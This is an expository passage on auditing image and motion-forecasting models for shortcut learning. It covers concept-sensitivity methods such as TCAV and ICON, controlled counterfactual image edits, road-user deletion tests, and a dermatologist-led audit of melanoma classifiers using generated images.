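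A high overlap does not show that a heatmap explains the model's decision. As Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *MedicalPatchNet*, a method that neatly outlines fluid around the lungs is a poor explanation if the model based its decision on something else. A low overlap could mean either that the map is wrong about a sound model or that it accurately shows a model using a shortcut. Overlap therefore depends on both how faithful the map is and how good the model's reasons are.

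### Measuring sensitivity to a concept

Concept scores let a domain expert ask about a feature by name, even if it has no fixed place in the image. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for this called TCAV. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, an auditor collects pictures of striped things (30 were enough in some of the paper's experiments) and a set of random pictures. She runs both sets through the network and records the activations, which are the numbers one internal layer computes for each picture. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, v<sub>C</sub>, points towards "more striped".

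Next she measures how the zebra score changes when the activations of a zebra picture x move slightly in that direction. If f(x) stands for the activations and h for the rest of the network, from that layer to the zebra score, the sensitivity is

S<sub>C</sub>(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v<sub>C</sub>.

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this number is positive. Any set of pictures yields some direction, even a meaningless one, so the auditor repeats the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. She keeps the concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. A high score doesn't mean a large effect, because the score counts only the sign. A concept that raises the output by a tiny amount in every picture scores 1.

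Kim and colleagues checked the method on networks trained with captions written into the images, such as the word "cab" under a taxi. They tested the networks on images without captions to see how much they depended on the words, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people who saw attribution maps for the same networks correctly identified whether the caption or the picture mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

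They also examined a model that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. The model often graded mild cases as moderate. TCAV indicated that, when assigning the mild grade, the model gave weight to a type of aneurysm more typical of moderate disease. The doctor they consulted said she would want the model to give this sign less weight for the mild grade. A heatmap could have shown her where on the retina to look, but she would have had to guess which of the signs there mattered.

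### Readable is not the same as used

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a layer's activations whether an image contains a concept, such as a ruler. Later layers may not use that information, so the probe's accuracy doesn't measure how important the concept is to the decision, though auditors often treat it as if it did.

The images used for the audit can add a second error. If most of the melanomas in these images appear next to a ruler, a direction that separates images with and without rulers will also partly separate melanomas from harmless moles. Moving along that direction then raises the melanoma score even in a model that ignores rulers.

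Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, developed a method to reduce both errors. ICON divides up the variation in a layer's activations among all the concepts that the auditor supplies, together with the correct label. It first finds combinations of concepts that vary most closely with combinations of activations. Within each combination it then adds the concepts one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest, and credits each only with the variation that the stronger ones left unexplained. The shares of the concepts and the label, plus an unexplained remainder σ², add up to one:

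Σ<sub>k</sub> Imp(c<sub>k</sub>) + σ² = 1.

To test ICON on a known shortcut, the researchers added an artificial microscope lens to images from a public collection of skin images. They trained ten networks, varying the share of melanoma images with the lens from 0% to 90%, and audited all ten on the same test images. The concepts were nine artefacts and nine diagnoses. The lens's share of the concepts' total importance at the output rose from about 0% in the network trained without the lens to 43% in the network trained with it in 90% of melanoma images.

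The researchers then used the clean network to check the methods for false alarms. Its training images never included the microscope, so the microscope's correct score was zero. They audited the network on test sets in which the correlation between microscope and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's score for the microscope stayed below 1% in the last two layers. The linear probe's score rose with the correlation to as much as 12%, while TCAV and another method based on concept directions gave scores that stayed high and fluctuated.

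In a similar test, the researchers took test images that already contained the microscope and added a timestamp, which appeared in no training set. They audited a network that had learned the microscope shortcut. ICON's score for the timestamp again stayed below 1%. One of the direction-based methods scored it at about 9%, and TCAV's score ranged from 0.5% to 11% across test sets.

Comparing layers shows most directly the difference between information that can be read from a network and information the network uses. The early layers of both the clean network and a network with the shortcut carried information about the microscope, because the images contained it. This information disappeared several layers before the output in the clean network but persisted to the end in the network with the shortcut.

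Rane and colleagues also applied ICON to brain scans, where nobody knew in advance what the network relied on. The network could tell binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. The linear probe suggested that it used sex, binge drinking itself and several health-related factors. ICON attributed the output mainly to sex, and almost nothing more to binge drinking. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, so most of its apparent ability to detect drinking had come from detecting sex.

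ICON keeps false alarms low by giving variation shared between correlated concepts to the stronger one. This is a convention, and it can hide a weak but real shortcut that correlates with a stronger concept. The method also assumes that the network represents concepts linearly, and it can't identify a concept that the auditor left out. A large share of unexplained variation may indicate such an omission. In a network that predicted age from brain scans, 30 concepts and age itself left 22% of the variation in the output unexplained. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming ICON's findings with targeted tests, because ICON only observes the network and doesn't change anything in it.

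### Comparing a melanoma model with the ABCDE rule

TCAV and ICON start from concepts that the auditor supplies, whereas SemanticLens, described in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025), starts from the network's own components. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most strongly, crops them to the relevant part and passes them to a second model that relates images to text. This places the neuron in the same space as written descriptions, so an auditor can search the neurons for "ruler" as she would search a photo library. A separate calculation estimates how much each neuron contributed to a particular output.

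Researchers audited a network that distinguished melanoma from other skin conditions. Dermatologists look for melanoma with the ABCDE rule: asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving. The researchers translated each letter into visible features, such as a ragged border or a blue-white veil, and also listed known artefacts. A single photograph can't show a mole evolving, so they used a crusty surface instead. A dermatologist would have to judge whether that is an adequate substitute.

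Several of the network's neurons responded to legitimate signs, including the blue-white veil and irregular streaks. Others responded to a measurement scale, blue plasters and red skin. Red skin and plasters contributed strongly to "not melanoma", and the scale contributed slightly more to "melanoma" than to "not melanoma". A model that treats a plaster as a sign that a lesion is harmless could miss a cancer in a patient wearing one.

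Dreyer and colleagues then removed the neurons they had linked to artefacts, 40 of the 512 in the layer before the output. Adding a red tint to the test images still reduced accuracy on those without melanoma by more than 20%. The labelling had correctly revealed a dependence on red skin, but information about redness also reached the output by other routes. An auditor can therefore use neuron labels to establish that an artefact deserves investigation, but a network may still use rulers even if none of its neurons is labelled "ruler".

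The labels are also only as good as the second model's knowledge of the subject, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Dreyer and colleagues found neurons harder to interpret in vision transformers than in older convolutional networks. Their skin experiments and those of Rane and colleagues both used VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, so the results may not carry over to the large models that developers now build on.

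### Models built to show their evidence

Instead of explaining a finished network, developers can design one whose evidence is visible from the start. Wienholt and colleagues divide a chest X-ray into 64 square patches. The network scores each patch without seeing the others, and the average of the 64 scores determines the diagnosis:

Z = (1/64) Σ<sub>i</sub> z<sub>i</sub>.

A map of the patch scores z<sub>i</sub> shows exactly what each patch contributed. The network that produces these scores was almost as accurate as an ordinary network of the same type, with an AUC of 0.907 compared with 0.908. The most highlighted point lay inside the radiologists' marking in 48.5% of cases, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM maps of the ordinary network. The remaining cases may include shortcuts, legitimate context and misses due to the coarse patches. The map also doesn't show which features within a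 patch produced its score. For example, a scanner's characteristic contrast could influence the scores of all 64 patches.

Concept-based models also show what the evidence is. A first stage estimates concepts, such as "irregular border", and a second stage derives the answer from those estimates. *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, 2025) applies a related idea to driving. Its detector learns a vector for each of several concepts, such as parts of the body. Training pulls representations of the same concept together and pushes those of different concepts apart. When the detector reports a pedestrian, an engineer can see which body parts it found from how similar its representations are to the concept vectors. Feifel trained it on labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones, and reports that it adapted successfully to real scenes.

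This is a clear improvement for the crosswalk problem, because a driving-safety specialist can object to a detection that rests on no body parts. But the vector for "leg" also comes from a neural network. If legs and crosswalks usually appeared together in training, the stripes might raise the similarity to "leg", and the explanation would list a body part when the detection relied on the stripes. A concept's name describes what the developers intended it to detect, so someone still has to test what it responds to.

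Concept-based models can also suffer from leakage, where the concept estimates carry information about things other than the named concepts. Suppose the first stage of a melanoma model passes a single number for "irregular border" to the second stage, and a dermatologist reads anything above 0.5 as "yes". During training, the first stage could learn to output 0.90 for an irregular border when there is no ruler in the image and 0.95 when there is one. If the second stage classifies everything above 0.93 as melanoma, the diagnosis for a lesion with an irregular border depends on the ruler. The dermatologist sees "irregular border: yes" in both cases and has no reason to object.

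Developers can reduce leakage by passing on only "yes" or "no", which prevents gradations from carrying hidden information but also discards real information about how irregular a border is. They can also train the two stages separately, so that errors in the final answer don't train the first stage to encode extra information. Neither measure helps if the first stage learned to recognise irregular borders partly by the presence of a ruler. A tester can check for this by adding a ruler to an image without changing the mole and seeing whether the estimate for "irregular border" changes.

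## How does changing the input test a suspected reason?

Editing an image, for example by adding a ruler to a photograph of a mole, can settle whether a model depends on a suspected feature, but an edit rarely changes only one thing. Software that erases a crosswalk from a road scene may also leave a smooth patch or a faint seam, and the model may respond to that instead. A careful tester therefore makes a second edit that leaves similar traces but keeps the crosswalk.

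### The procedure

The tester first names the feature and decides what counts as removing it. "The crosswalk" could mean the white stripes alone, or also the lowered kerb and the sign beside it, and the result may depend on the choice. She then makes two edited copies of each image. In one, she erases only the feature. In the other, the control, she uses the same tool to erase an equally large area that doesn't contain the feature. She runs the model on the original and both copies.

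Let f be the model's score, x<sub>i</sub> an original image, x<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup> the copy without the feature and x<sub>i</sub><sup>c</sup> the control copy. The average effect of the feature over n images, net of the control, is

E = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> { [f(x<sub>i</sub>) − f(x<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup>)] − [f(x<sub>i</sub>) − f(x<sub>i</sub><sup>c</sup>)] }.

The first bracket is the drop in the score when the tester removes the feature, and the second is the drop caused by the editing itself. The original score cancels out, which leaves the average of f(x<sub>i</sub><sup>c</sup>) − f(x<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup>). The tester still needs the original score to check the second bracket, because a large value means that the editing tool itself changes the model's score.

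Suppose a detector gives a woman on a crosswalk a pedestrian score of 0.91. Erasing the crosswalk lowers the score to 0.49, a drop of 0.42, while erasing an equal patch of road elsewhere lowers it by only 0.05. The crosswalk therefore accounts for 0.42 − 0.05 = 0.37 of the score. If the detector reports pedestrians only at 0.5 or above, it no longer reports the woman once the crosswalk is erased. In another frame, the same effect might lower the score from 0.99 to 0.62 and leave the report unchanged, so a tester who counted only changed reports would miss it.

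To make a claim about more than one frame, the tester needs to average the net effect over many frames. If the average over 100 frames is 0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.20, its standard error is 0.02, and the tester can be fairly sure that the crosswalk matters in frames of this kind.

Editing a patch of bare road is a convenient control but a weak one, because replacing road with more road hardly alters the picture, whereas erasing a crosswalk's white stripes changes thousands of pixels. Swapping the crosswalk for a different one would alter the picture about as much as erasing it, but would keep the feature. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) uses controls of this type, such as replacing the background with another of the same kind or moving a watermark within the image. Its earlier controls, slight changes in blur or brightness, were too weak because the test images had extreme scores, and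 almost any large edit tends to move an extreme score towards the middle. A tester who picked the 50 frames in which her detector was most confident would have the same problem.

Testers also apply this procedure to things other than objects, such as the tint of a skin photograph or the text written by a driving VLA. This vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes about the scene and outputs a path for the car.

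### Two expectations

If a model is right for the right reasons, its output should change when relevant features of the input change and stay the same when only irrelevant ones do. Erasing a pedestrian from an image should sharply lower a pedestrian detector's score, but erasing the crosswalk should not affect it. The crosswalk may be relevant to a model that predicts whether the pedestrian will step into the road. A domain expert should decide which features are relevant before anyone runs the test, because it is easy to justify a result afterwards.

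Both expectations need testing, because a faulty detector that gave every image a score of 0.91 would keep that score whether the crosswalk or the woman was removed.

### Deleting road users from traffic scenes

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, tested both expectations on motion forecasting, in which a self-driving car's software predicts how traffic will move over the next few seconds. The Google and Waymo researchers asked models to predict the path of the car that had recorded the scene. The models receive a map and a list of tracked road users' positions over time, rather than an image. The researchers could therefore delete a cyclist just by marking her entries as invalid, without leaving smudged pixels.

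Roelofs and colleagues used human labellers to decide whose deletion should matter. The labellers watched 20-second recordings and marked every causal road user, defined as "one whose presence would modify or influence human driver behavior in any way". Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as causal if any one of them marked it. Labellers were told to mark a road user if they were unsure. The main test deletes every unmarked road user, so a missing mark could remove someone the driver was responding to, while an unnecessary mark does little harm.

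On average, 13% of the road users in a scene were causal. All five labellers agreed on most of these, but 24% were marked by only one labeller. People disagree about what influences a driver even when they have a broad definition and a clear instruction.

Each model proposes six possible paths. Its error e is the average distance between the car's real path and the closest of the six. Roelofs and colleagues measured how much the error shifted in each scene after a deletion:

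Abs(Δ) = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> |e<sub>i</sub>(after) − e<sub>i</sub>(before)|.

Taking the absolute value of each change in error prevents improvements in some scenes from cancelling deteriorations in others. When the researchers deleted all the non-causal road users, the average absolute change was between 0.07 and 0.23 metres across six models, or 25 to 38% of the original error. These percentages include improvements, so they don't measure how much worse the forecasts became. MultiPath++ had the largest relative change, but its average error rose by only 5%, from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because many of its forecasts improved. The error hardly changed in most scenes, but it changed by more than a metre in a few. In one of those, some predicted paths turned right in the middle of a straight road.

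The researchers also deleted other groups, including a control group of randomly chosen non-causal road users, equal in number to the causal ones in the scene.

| Road users deleted | Average shift, six models | Forecasts that improved, MultiPath++ |
|---|---|---|
| All causal | 0.145 m | 42.7% |
| All non-causal | 0.131 m | 43.0% |
| Non-causal, equal in number to the causal | 0.051 m | 49.6% |
| All stationary | 0.089 m | 51.0% |

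The control matches the number of road users deleted, because there are far more non-causal road users than causal ones and deleting more of them has a larger effect. Without this control, the first two rows would suggest that the models hardly distinguish the road users who matter from those who don't. When equal numbers were deleted, removing the causal ones shifted the error almost three times as much, a net difference of 0.094 metres. Distance may explain part of that difference. Causal road users were 28 metres from the car on average, compared with 49 metres for all road users, and the models generally reacted less to deletions further away. A stricter control would match distance as well as number.

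The results also show why a low shift isn't good in itself. Another measure compares the predicted paths before and after a deletion, without using the real path. By that measure, the Wayformer model changed least when non-causal road users were deleted, but also when causal ones were. Roelofs and colleagues concluded that it may simply be less sensitive to deletions of any kind.

### Why forecasts improved

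Deleting all the causal road users improved 42.7% of the forecasts (last column of the table). This is puzzling, because if a cyclist influenced the driver, a model that no longer receives her position should predict the driver's path less accurately.

Some of this is probably chance. An edit with almost no effect will raise the error about as often as it lowers it, and the milder deletions in the table improved close to half the forecasts. The labelling rule may also explain some of it, because labellers marked doubtful cases as causal, and some of those road users may not have influenced the driver.

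But the models also misused information about other road users. In one scene, a model failed to predict that the car would drive straight on, possibly because of a non-causal road user in front of it. After the deletion, the model predicted this correctly. Roelofs and colleagues also suspected that models use the positions of other vehicles, instead of the map, to infer where the road is, since some forecasts broke the rules of the road once those vehicles were gone.

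Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, examined this misuse one road user at a time. They calculated how much adding each road user changed the forecast error, averaged over many combinations of the others. A few road users reduced the error and many increased it. The model QEANet had an error of 1.116 metres with no other road users in its input, 1.053 with all of them, and 0.961 with only the helpful ones, so including the harmful ones cancelled more than half of the possible reduction in error.

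The size of that gain is uncertain, because Jost and colleagues needed the car's real path to identify the helpful road users. Choosing them with hindsight would improve the result somewhat even if their influence were random. In scenes from Waymo's dataset, which Roelofs and colleagues also used, the same selection reduced the error of a model named MTR only from 0.700 to 0.695 metres.

A comparison between copies of one model is harder to dismiss. Five copies of QEANet, trained on the same data with different random seeds, differed in which road users helped their forecasts almost as much as they would have by chance. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, here in the reasons for individual forecasts. For MTR, road users whom human labellers had marked as causal were only slightly more likely than others to improve the forecast. If a model uses the road users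 who matter so poorly, deleting them will often not worsen its forecast.

Jost and colleagues also repeated the deletion test. Deleting the causal road users shifted the error by 61.7% for MTR and 72.7% for another model, EDA, while deleting non-causal ones shifted it by 12.7% and 17.0%. That is a much clearer separation than in the 2022 models. Adding a component meant to filter out unhelpful information lowered all four figures, so it also made the models less sensitive to the road users who mattered.

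### Was the test fair?

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, objected that some of the forecasts in the 2022 test should have changed, because labellers had marked only direct influences. In a queue of five cars, for example, they were told to count only the car immediately ahead of the driver, although braking at the front would eventually affect the driver too. An elderly pedestrian may also cause another pedestrian to step aside into the car's path. The elderly pedestrian is left unmarked, even though the driver wouldn't have slowed down without her.

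Small influences can also add up. A labeller may be right that the driver would have behaved the same if any one person in a crowd had been absent, but the driver might still have behaved differently on an empty street. Rahimi and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation of pedestrians who avoid one another. The simulated person often took a different path when more than two non-causal neighbours were removed.

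A simulation can also show the path a person would have taken without a given neighbour, which a recording of real traffic cannot. Rahimi and colleagues deleted one neighbour at a time from scenes with 8 to 18 people, ran each scene again, and compared the true change in path with the change that six forecasting models predicted. The average error was at most 0.05 for non-causal neighbours and at least 0.33 for causal ones. They concluded that the models were fairly robust to irrelevant neighbours, and that their main weakness was underestimating the effect of relevant ones, particularly those who affected the path indirectly, through somebody else.

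The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. A model that ignored everybody would have almost no error on non-causal neighbours, because the right answer for them is close to zero. Simulated pedestrians who follow fixed rules are also easier to predict than drivers. Still, the objection weakens the main 2022 result, since the shift of 25 to 38% probably includes some correct changes. The objection applies less to the control deletions, which shifted the error by 8 to 16%, because they removed fewer people.

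Other researchers have since used the idea. *Curb Your Attention* (2024) ran the deletion test on a forecasting model designed to attend mainly to causal road users. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) applied the distinction to world models, which generate simulated traffic for training driving software. It proposed judging them on the road users who affect the car.

### Removing a cue inside the network

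A perception expert with access to a network's internals could try to test a suspected reason without editing the image. Each layer of an image network holds numbers for different parts of the picture, so she could overwrite the numbers for the crosswalk area and see whether the output changes. Wang and Lu found in *Inference Dynamics* (November 2026) that the result depends heavily on the choice of layer.

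One of Wang and Lu's datasets, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of the birds appear on the background that matches their type, so a classifier can use the background as a shortcut. For each test image, Wang and Lu made a copy with the same bird on the opposite background. They kept only the pairs in which changing the background lowered the predicted class's score by at least 0.5, measured before the network converts scores to probabilities. The classifier therefore demonstrably used the background in every pair they studied.

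They then ran the network on both versions. At one layer l, they copied the numbers for the background area from the run with the new background into the run with the original one, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. If z(x) is the score for the original image, z(x<sup>−</sup>) the score for the edited image and z<sub>l</sub> the score after the replacement at layer l, the share of the background's effect that the replacement undoes is

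W<sub>l</sub> = [z(x) − z<sub>l</sub>] / [z(x) − z(x<sup>−</sup>)].

A value of 1 means the replacement works as well as editing the image, and 0 means it has no effect. Wang and Lu repeated this at each layer, for two types of network and for a second dataset with two shortcuts, the background behind a car and an object beside it. In 86 to 93% of the pairs, depending on the dataset and network, W<sub>l</sub> fell to 0.2 or below and stayed there for at least three layers. The drop typically happened around 60% of the way through the network. By then, information about the cue had usually spread beyond the area where it started.

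The paper's subtitle states that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed". This means that a cue that entered with the image still has an effect after the researchers remove it from its original location in the network. A classifier can't use a background that was never in its input.

Wang and Lu ran control experiments to check that the pattern was specific to the cue. They replaced the background with another of the same kind, and they overwrote random areas of the same size, five for each pair and layer. Neither produced the pattern, but overwriting areas right next to the cue had an intermediate effect. Enlarging the overwritten area delayed the loss of control but didn't prevent it.

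Some loss of control in the last layers is unsurprising, because one of the two networks was a vision transformer. Vision transformers usually take their answer from a separate summary token, which Wang and Lu never overwrote. How early the loss began is more informative. A tester who overwrites the crosswalk area in a late layer and sees no change can't conclude that the crosswalk was irrelevant. Dreyer and colleagues ran into a similar limit when they removed neurons from their melanoma model. Changing the image itself avoids this problem because the cue never enters the network.

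### Unnatural edits

The crudest way to remove something from an image is to cover it with a grey or black box. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) showed that many networks respond to the box itself. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces an example in which researchers masked parts of a photograph of a flatworm. A convolutional network gave a wrong answer whichever parts they covered. One such answer was "crossword puzzle", which fits a picture full of square gaps. A vision transformer kept its original answer or gave a sensible alternative. A tester who covered a crosswalk this way might mistake the effect of the box for the effect of removing the crosswalk.

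Most testers now use inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with plausible content. The edited image looks natural, but what fills the gap depends on what the model has learned. A model trained on ordinary street scenes might add a parked car. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) addressed this by recreating all its edited scenes with an inpainting tool of a different design, and the main finding held. Two tools can still share a fault, but agreement between them makes it less likely that the finding was caused by the tool.

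Someone also has to check the edits. Wang and Lu limited how much an image could change outside the edited area, then inspected 100 image pairs for each dataset and editing method. If more than 5% had a visible seam, a remnant of the cue or damage to the main object, they revised the method and inspected again.

### Leftover shadows and entangled features

Software that edits an object out of an image often leaves behind the object's effects on its surroundings, such as its shadow. *GeoRemover* (2025) shows a picture in which one tool erased a child but not his shadow. Another tool, with more freedom to edit outside the marked area, removed the shadow but also erased an adult standing nearby. *BeyondMasks* (2026) found that in video, too, removing an object is often easier than removing its shadows and reflections.

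If a tester erases a pedestrian from an image but leaves the shadow, a good detector may still give a high score because it responds to the shadow's human shape. The tester may then wrongly conclude that the detector ignores bodies. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) therefore compared three removal tools before testing any driving model, and chose the one with the best ratings, which also removed shadows, reflections and glare.

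An editing tool can also change features that the tester meant to leave alone. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) studied software for changing one attribute of a portrait, such as smiling or apparent age. A common way of strengthening the requested change also exaggerated other attributes. If adding a smile also makes a face look younger, either the smile or the apparent age could have caused a change in the system's output. The tester can detect this problem by having people or a separate classifier check the other attributes before and after the edit.

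*Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) points out that changing one feature while holding everything else fixed gives the wrong image when that feature causes another. Without the pedestrian, for example, there would be no shadow of her. Whether to erase the shadow too depends on the question. The tester has to remove both to find out how the detector would respond to an empty road, but has to remove them separately to find out whether it relies on the body or the shadow, even though a shadow with no pedestrian could never occur.

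### Causes that mask each other

Even a flawless edit can fail to reveal a reason if another feature is enough to produce the output. Roelofs and colleagues describe two pedestrians who both block a car's path. Deleting road users one at a time would make both seem irrelevant. Deleting them in groups avoids this, but one could object that small influences add up.

The same can happen within a single image. Suppose a detector gives these scores to four versions of a frame:

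| Version of the frame | Pedestrian score |
|---|---|
| Body and crosswalk | 0.91 |
| Body, no crosswalk | 0.89 |
| Crosswalk, no body | 0.87 |
| Neither | 0.06 |

Erasing both the crosswalk and the body lowers the score by 0.85. Erasing only the crosswalk lowers it by 0.02 and erasing only the body lowers it by 0.04, so both seem unimportant when tested separately. The fault is visible in the third row, where the detector reports a pedestrian on an empty crosswalk. A tester could have found this without the full table by adding the suspected feature where it was absent, here by painting a crosswalk onto an empty road.

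Wang and Lu's car images had only two cues, so they could also make versions with both removed. A complete test of k features that can each be present or absent needs 2<sup>k</sup> versions of every image, or 1,024 for ten features. Jost and colleagues handled larger numbers by sampling combinations at random. In a review of a perception system, a domain expert can narrow the choice by naming the few combinations that are both likely to occur on the road and dangerous to get wrong.

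## How do domain experts and perception experts review a model together?

An intervention can establish whether a model depends on a particular feature, but someone must first suspect that feature and later judge whether the dependence is acceptable. In a joint review, domain experts and perception experts divide this work.

### The five steps

Domain experts start by writing down which features must matter to the decision, which may matter and which must not. For a melanoma classifier, a dermatologist might say that irregular pigmentation must matter, and that rulers in the photo and the camera's colour balance must not. Sun damage around the mole could be listed as a feature that may matter, because it is evidence of a risk factor and not of the cancer itself.

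Perception experts then produce evidence, such as heatmaps, concept scores or altered images, of what the model uses. They need access to the model and enough experience with the tools to recognise when a pattern comes from the tool rather than the model.

Next, domain experts interpret the evidence without knowing which model it comes from or what answer the model gave. A perception expert who compares two versions of a mole may notice only that one is darker. A dermatologist may also see that the pigment network, a mesh of fine brown lines, has become irregular. If she knew which version the model had scored as malignant, she would probably look harder for signs of cancer in that one.

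Domain experts and perception experts sort the findings together. A dermatologist, for example, can say that redness around a mole sometimes accompanies melanoma, and a perception expert can say whether the evidence distinguishes inflamed skin from a reddish photograph. They also have to decide how to sort features that nobody listed at the start. Finally, the perception experts confirm the most important findings by experiment, using the controls that edited images need.

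It takes a perception expert to check whether a plausible explanation reflects what the model actually depends on, and a domain expert to judge whether that dependence is a fault. The five steps combine practices from several published reviews, none of which covered all five steps equally.

### How software generates counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is an image altered just enough to change the model's answer. In the experiments described so far, a tester chose a feature, changed it and watched the output. To make a counterfactual image, software starts from the desired output and searches for a change to the image that produces it. Reviewers can therefore discover features they didn't suspect.

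An unrestricted search usually finds tiny changes to many pixels that flip the model's answer but that people can't see. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* calls such a result a false counterfactual because it reveals nothing about the concepts the model relies on.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, restricted the search by adapting a method called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration. They trained a network, the generator, that takes a photograph and a target score between 0.05 (benign) and 0.95 (malignant) and returns an altered photograph. The classifier under review stays fixed. Training minimises the sum

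L = L<sub>GAN</sub> + 3 L<sub>rec</sub> + L<sub>f</sub>.

The last term, L<sub>f</sub>, is large when the classifier's score for the altered photograph is far from the target. L<sub>GAN</sub> is large when a second network, the discriminator, can distinguish the altered photograph from a real one. L<sub>rec</sub> measures how well the generator can restore the original. The researchers run the generator with the original's own score as the target, once on the original and once on the altered version, and compare both results with the original pixel by pixel. Restoring the patient's hair or skin is harder if the generator changed them unnecessarily.

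The method's inventors had used a weight of 100 on L<sub>rec</sub>. DeGrave and colleagues compromised on 3, lowering the weight until people could see the differences between the benign and malignant versions. What counts as "just enough to change the answer" therefore depends partly on what the researchers could see.

In the original method, the discriminator compared each altered image only with real images that had received a similar score. This could lead the generator to add anything common in high-scoring images, even if it had no effect on the classifier's output. DeGrave's thesis demonstrates this fault with a simple control. The team trained a classifier on ordinary skin images, then added a red dot to the corner of every melanoma image in the generator's training set. The classifier's training images did not contain the dot, so the classifier was unlikely to depend on it. The original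 method nevertheless changed the dot between the benign and malignant versions, which would have misled a reviewer. When the team changed the method so that the discriminator compared altered images with all real images, the generator no longer altered the dot.

Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual images have to look realistic. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that an audit doesn't need clinically plausible images, because its aim is to understand the classifier rather than the disease. The paper's method inserts parts of other images that are sufficient for the classifier to make a diagnosis. This removes the risk that a generator will hide something the classifier uses in order to make the image realistic. But dermatologists learn to read real skin, so a patchwork image may show them where the classifier's evidence is without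 letting them identify it. An unrealistic image may also make the classifier respond in ways it never would in a clinic. When a review depends on medical interpretation, realistic images seem worth the risk of hiding some of what the classifier uses.

### The dermatology audit

DeGrave and colleagues used these images in 2023 to review five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. The final version of their study is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). The classifiers were:

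- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic model that its developers had described as performing at the level of dermatologists
- ModelDerm, an academic model whose later version received approval for use in Europe
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two smartphone apps
- SIIM-ISIC, a smaller imitation of the winner of a 2020 competition.

The perception experts' job included obtaining the models. They extracted the two apps' networks from the installation files, rebuilt them in their own software and compared the rebuilt networks' outputs with the originals' on 1,000 images. For Scanoma, the correlation between the two sets of outputs was 0.99. Developers of several other models declined to share them.

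The team used 20,260 dermoscopic images from ISIC, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that also shows deeper layers of the skin, and 889 ordinary clinical photographs from Fitzpatrick17k. Each pairing of a classifier with an image collection needed its own generator, so the team trained ten. Each took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card.

For each original image, the dermatologists would compare a generated benign version with a generated malignant one. Using two generated images guards against mistaking artifacts of the generator for features that affect the classifier's decisions. The team discarded pairs that the classifier didn't place on opposite sides of its decision threshold, and two dermatologists rejected images with visible defects. The team kept an original only if its pairs passed for all five classifiers. This left 92 clinical photographs,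 to which the team added 100 dermoscopic images. The selection makes the classifiers easier to compare, but it limits the findings to images that all the generators handled well.

The same two dermatologists then examined every pair independently. The software shuffled the classifiers, the order of the pairs and the position of the malignant version. For each pair, the dermatologists first said which image looked more likely to be a melanoma, then recorded every difference they saw and its direction. They described the differences in their own words for the first 100 pairs, and the team grouped these descriptions into standard terms. For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists could select these terms from a menu or type new ones. A set of twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the full 960 pairs (192 originals for each of five classifiers) amounts to roughly 24 hours of reading for each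 dermatologist.

To summarise the readings for one classifier, the team calculated how often the dermatologists had recorded attribute a in direction d:

s(a, d) = (1/2n) Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>e</sub> s<sub>e,i</sub>(a, d).

Here n is the number of pairs, and s<sub>e,i</sub> is 1 if dermatologist e recorded the attribute in that direction for pair i, and 0 otherwise. The team called an attribute predominantly malignant if the dermatologists recorded it in the malignant direction more than twice as often as in the other. The score measures how often the dermatologists noticed a difference, not how strongly the classifier responded, since a subtle change can have a large effect on the output.

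### What the dermatologists found

Darker lesion pigmentation was the most frequent difference for every classifier and both collections, and it appeared in most pairs. The classifiers generally treated it as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, because its training data had included no images of this type. DeepDerm and the two apps also used atypical pigment networks in dermoscopic images. Other legitimate signs included the number of colours in a lesion and, particularly for SIIM-ISIC, a blue-white veil.

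The skin around the lesion also affected the classifiers' outputs, in ways that differed from medical practice and between classifiers. Scanoma and ModelDerm treated prominent skin grooves as a sign that a lesion was benign. Hair was usually associated with the benign version in dermoscopic images but sometimes with the malignant version in clinical photographs. A pink tint pushed some classifiers towards "benign" and others towards "malignant". The dermatologists found no medical literature establishing that these features of the surrounding skin are commonly used in diagnosis.

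Some of these features may be more than shortcuts. Hair and skin grooves can indicate which part of the body a photograph shows, and grooves can also reflect age or sun exposure. Brown spots on the surrounding skin first appeared in the audit as a feature of debatable relevance. DeGrave's thesis cites a study showing that melanomas have sun-damaged skin around them more often than harmless moles do, which strengthens the case for putting brown spots on the "may matter" list. Domain experts should therefore expect to revise their lists and record when and why they do.

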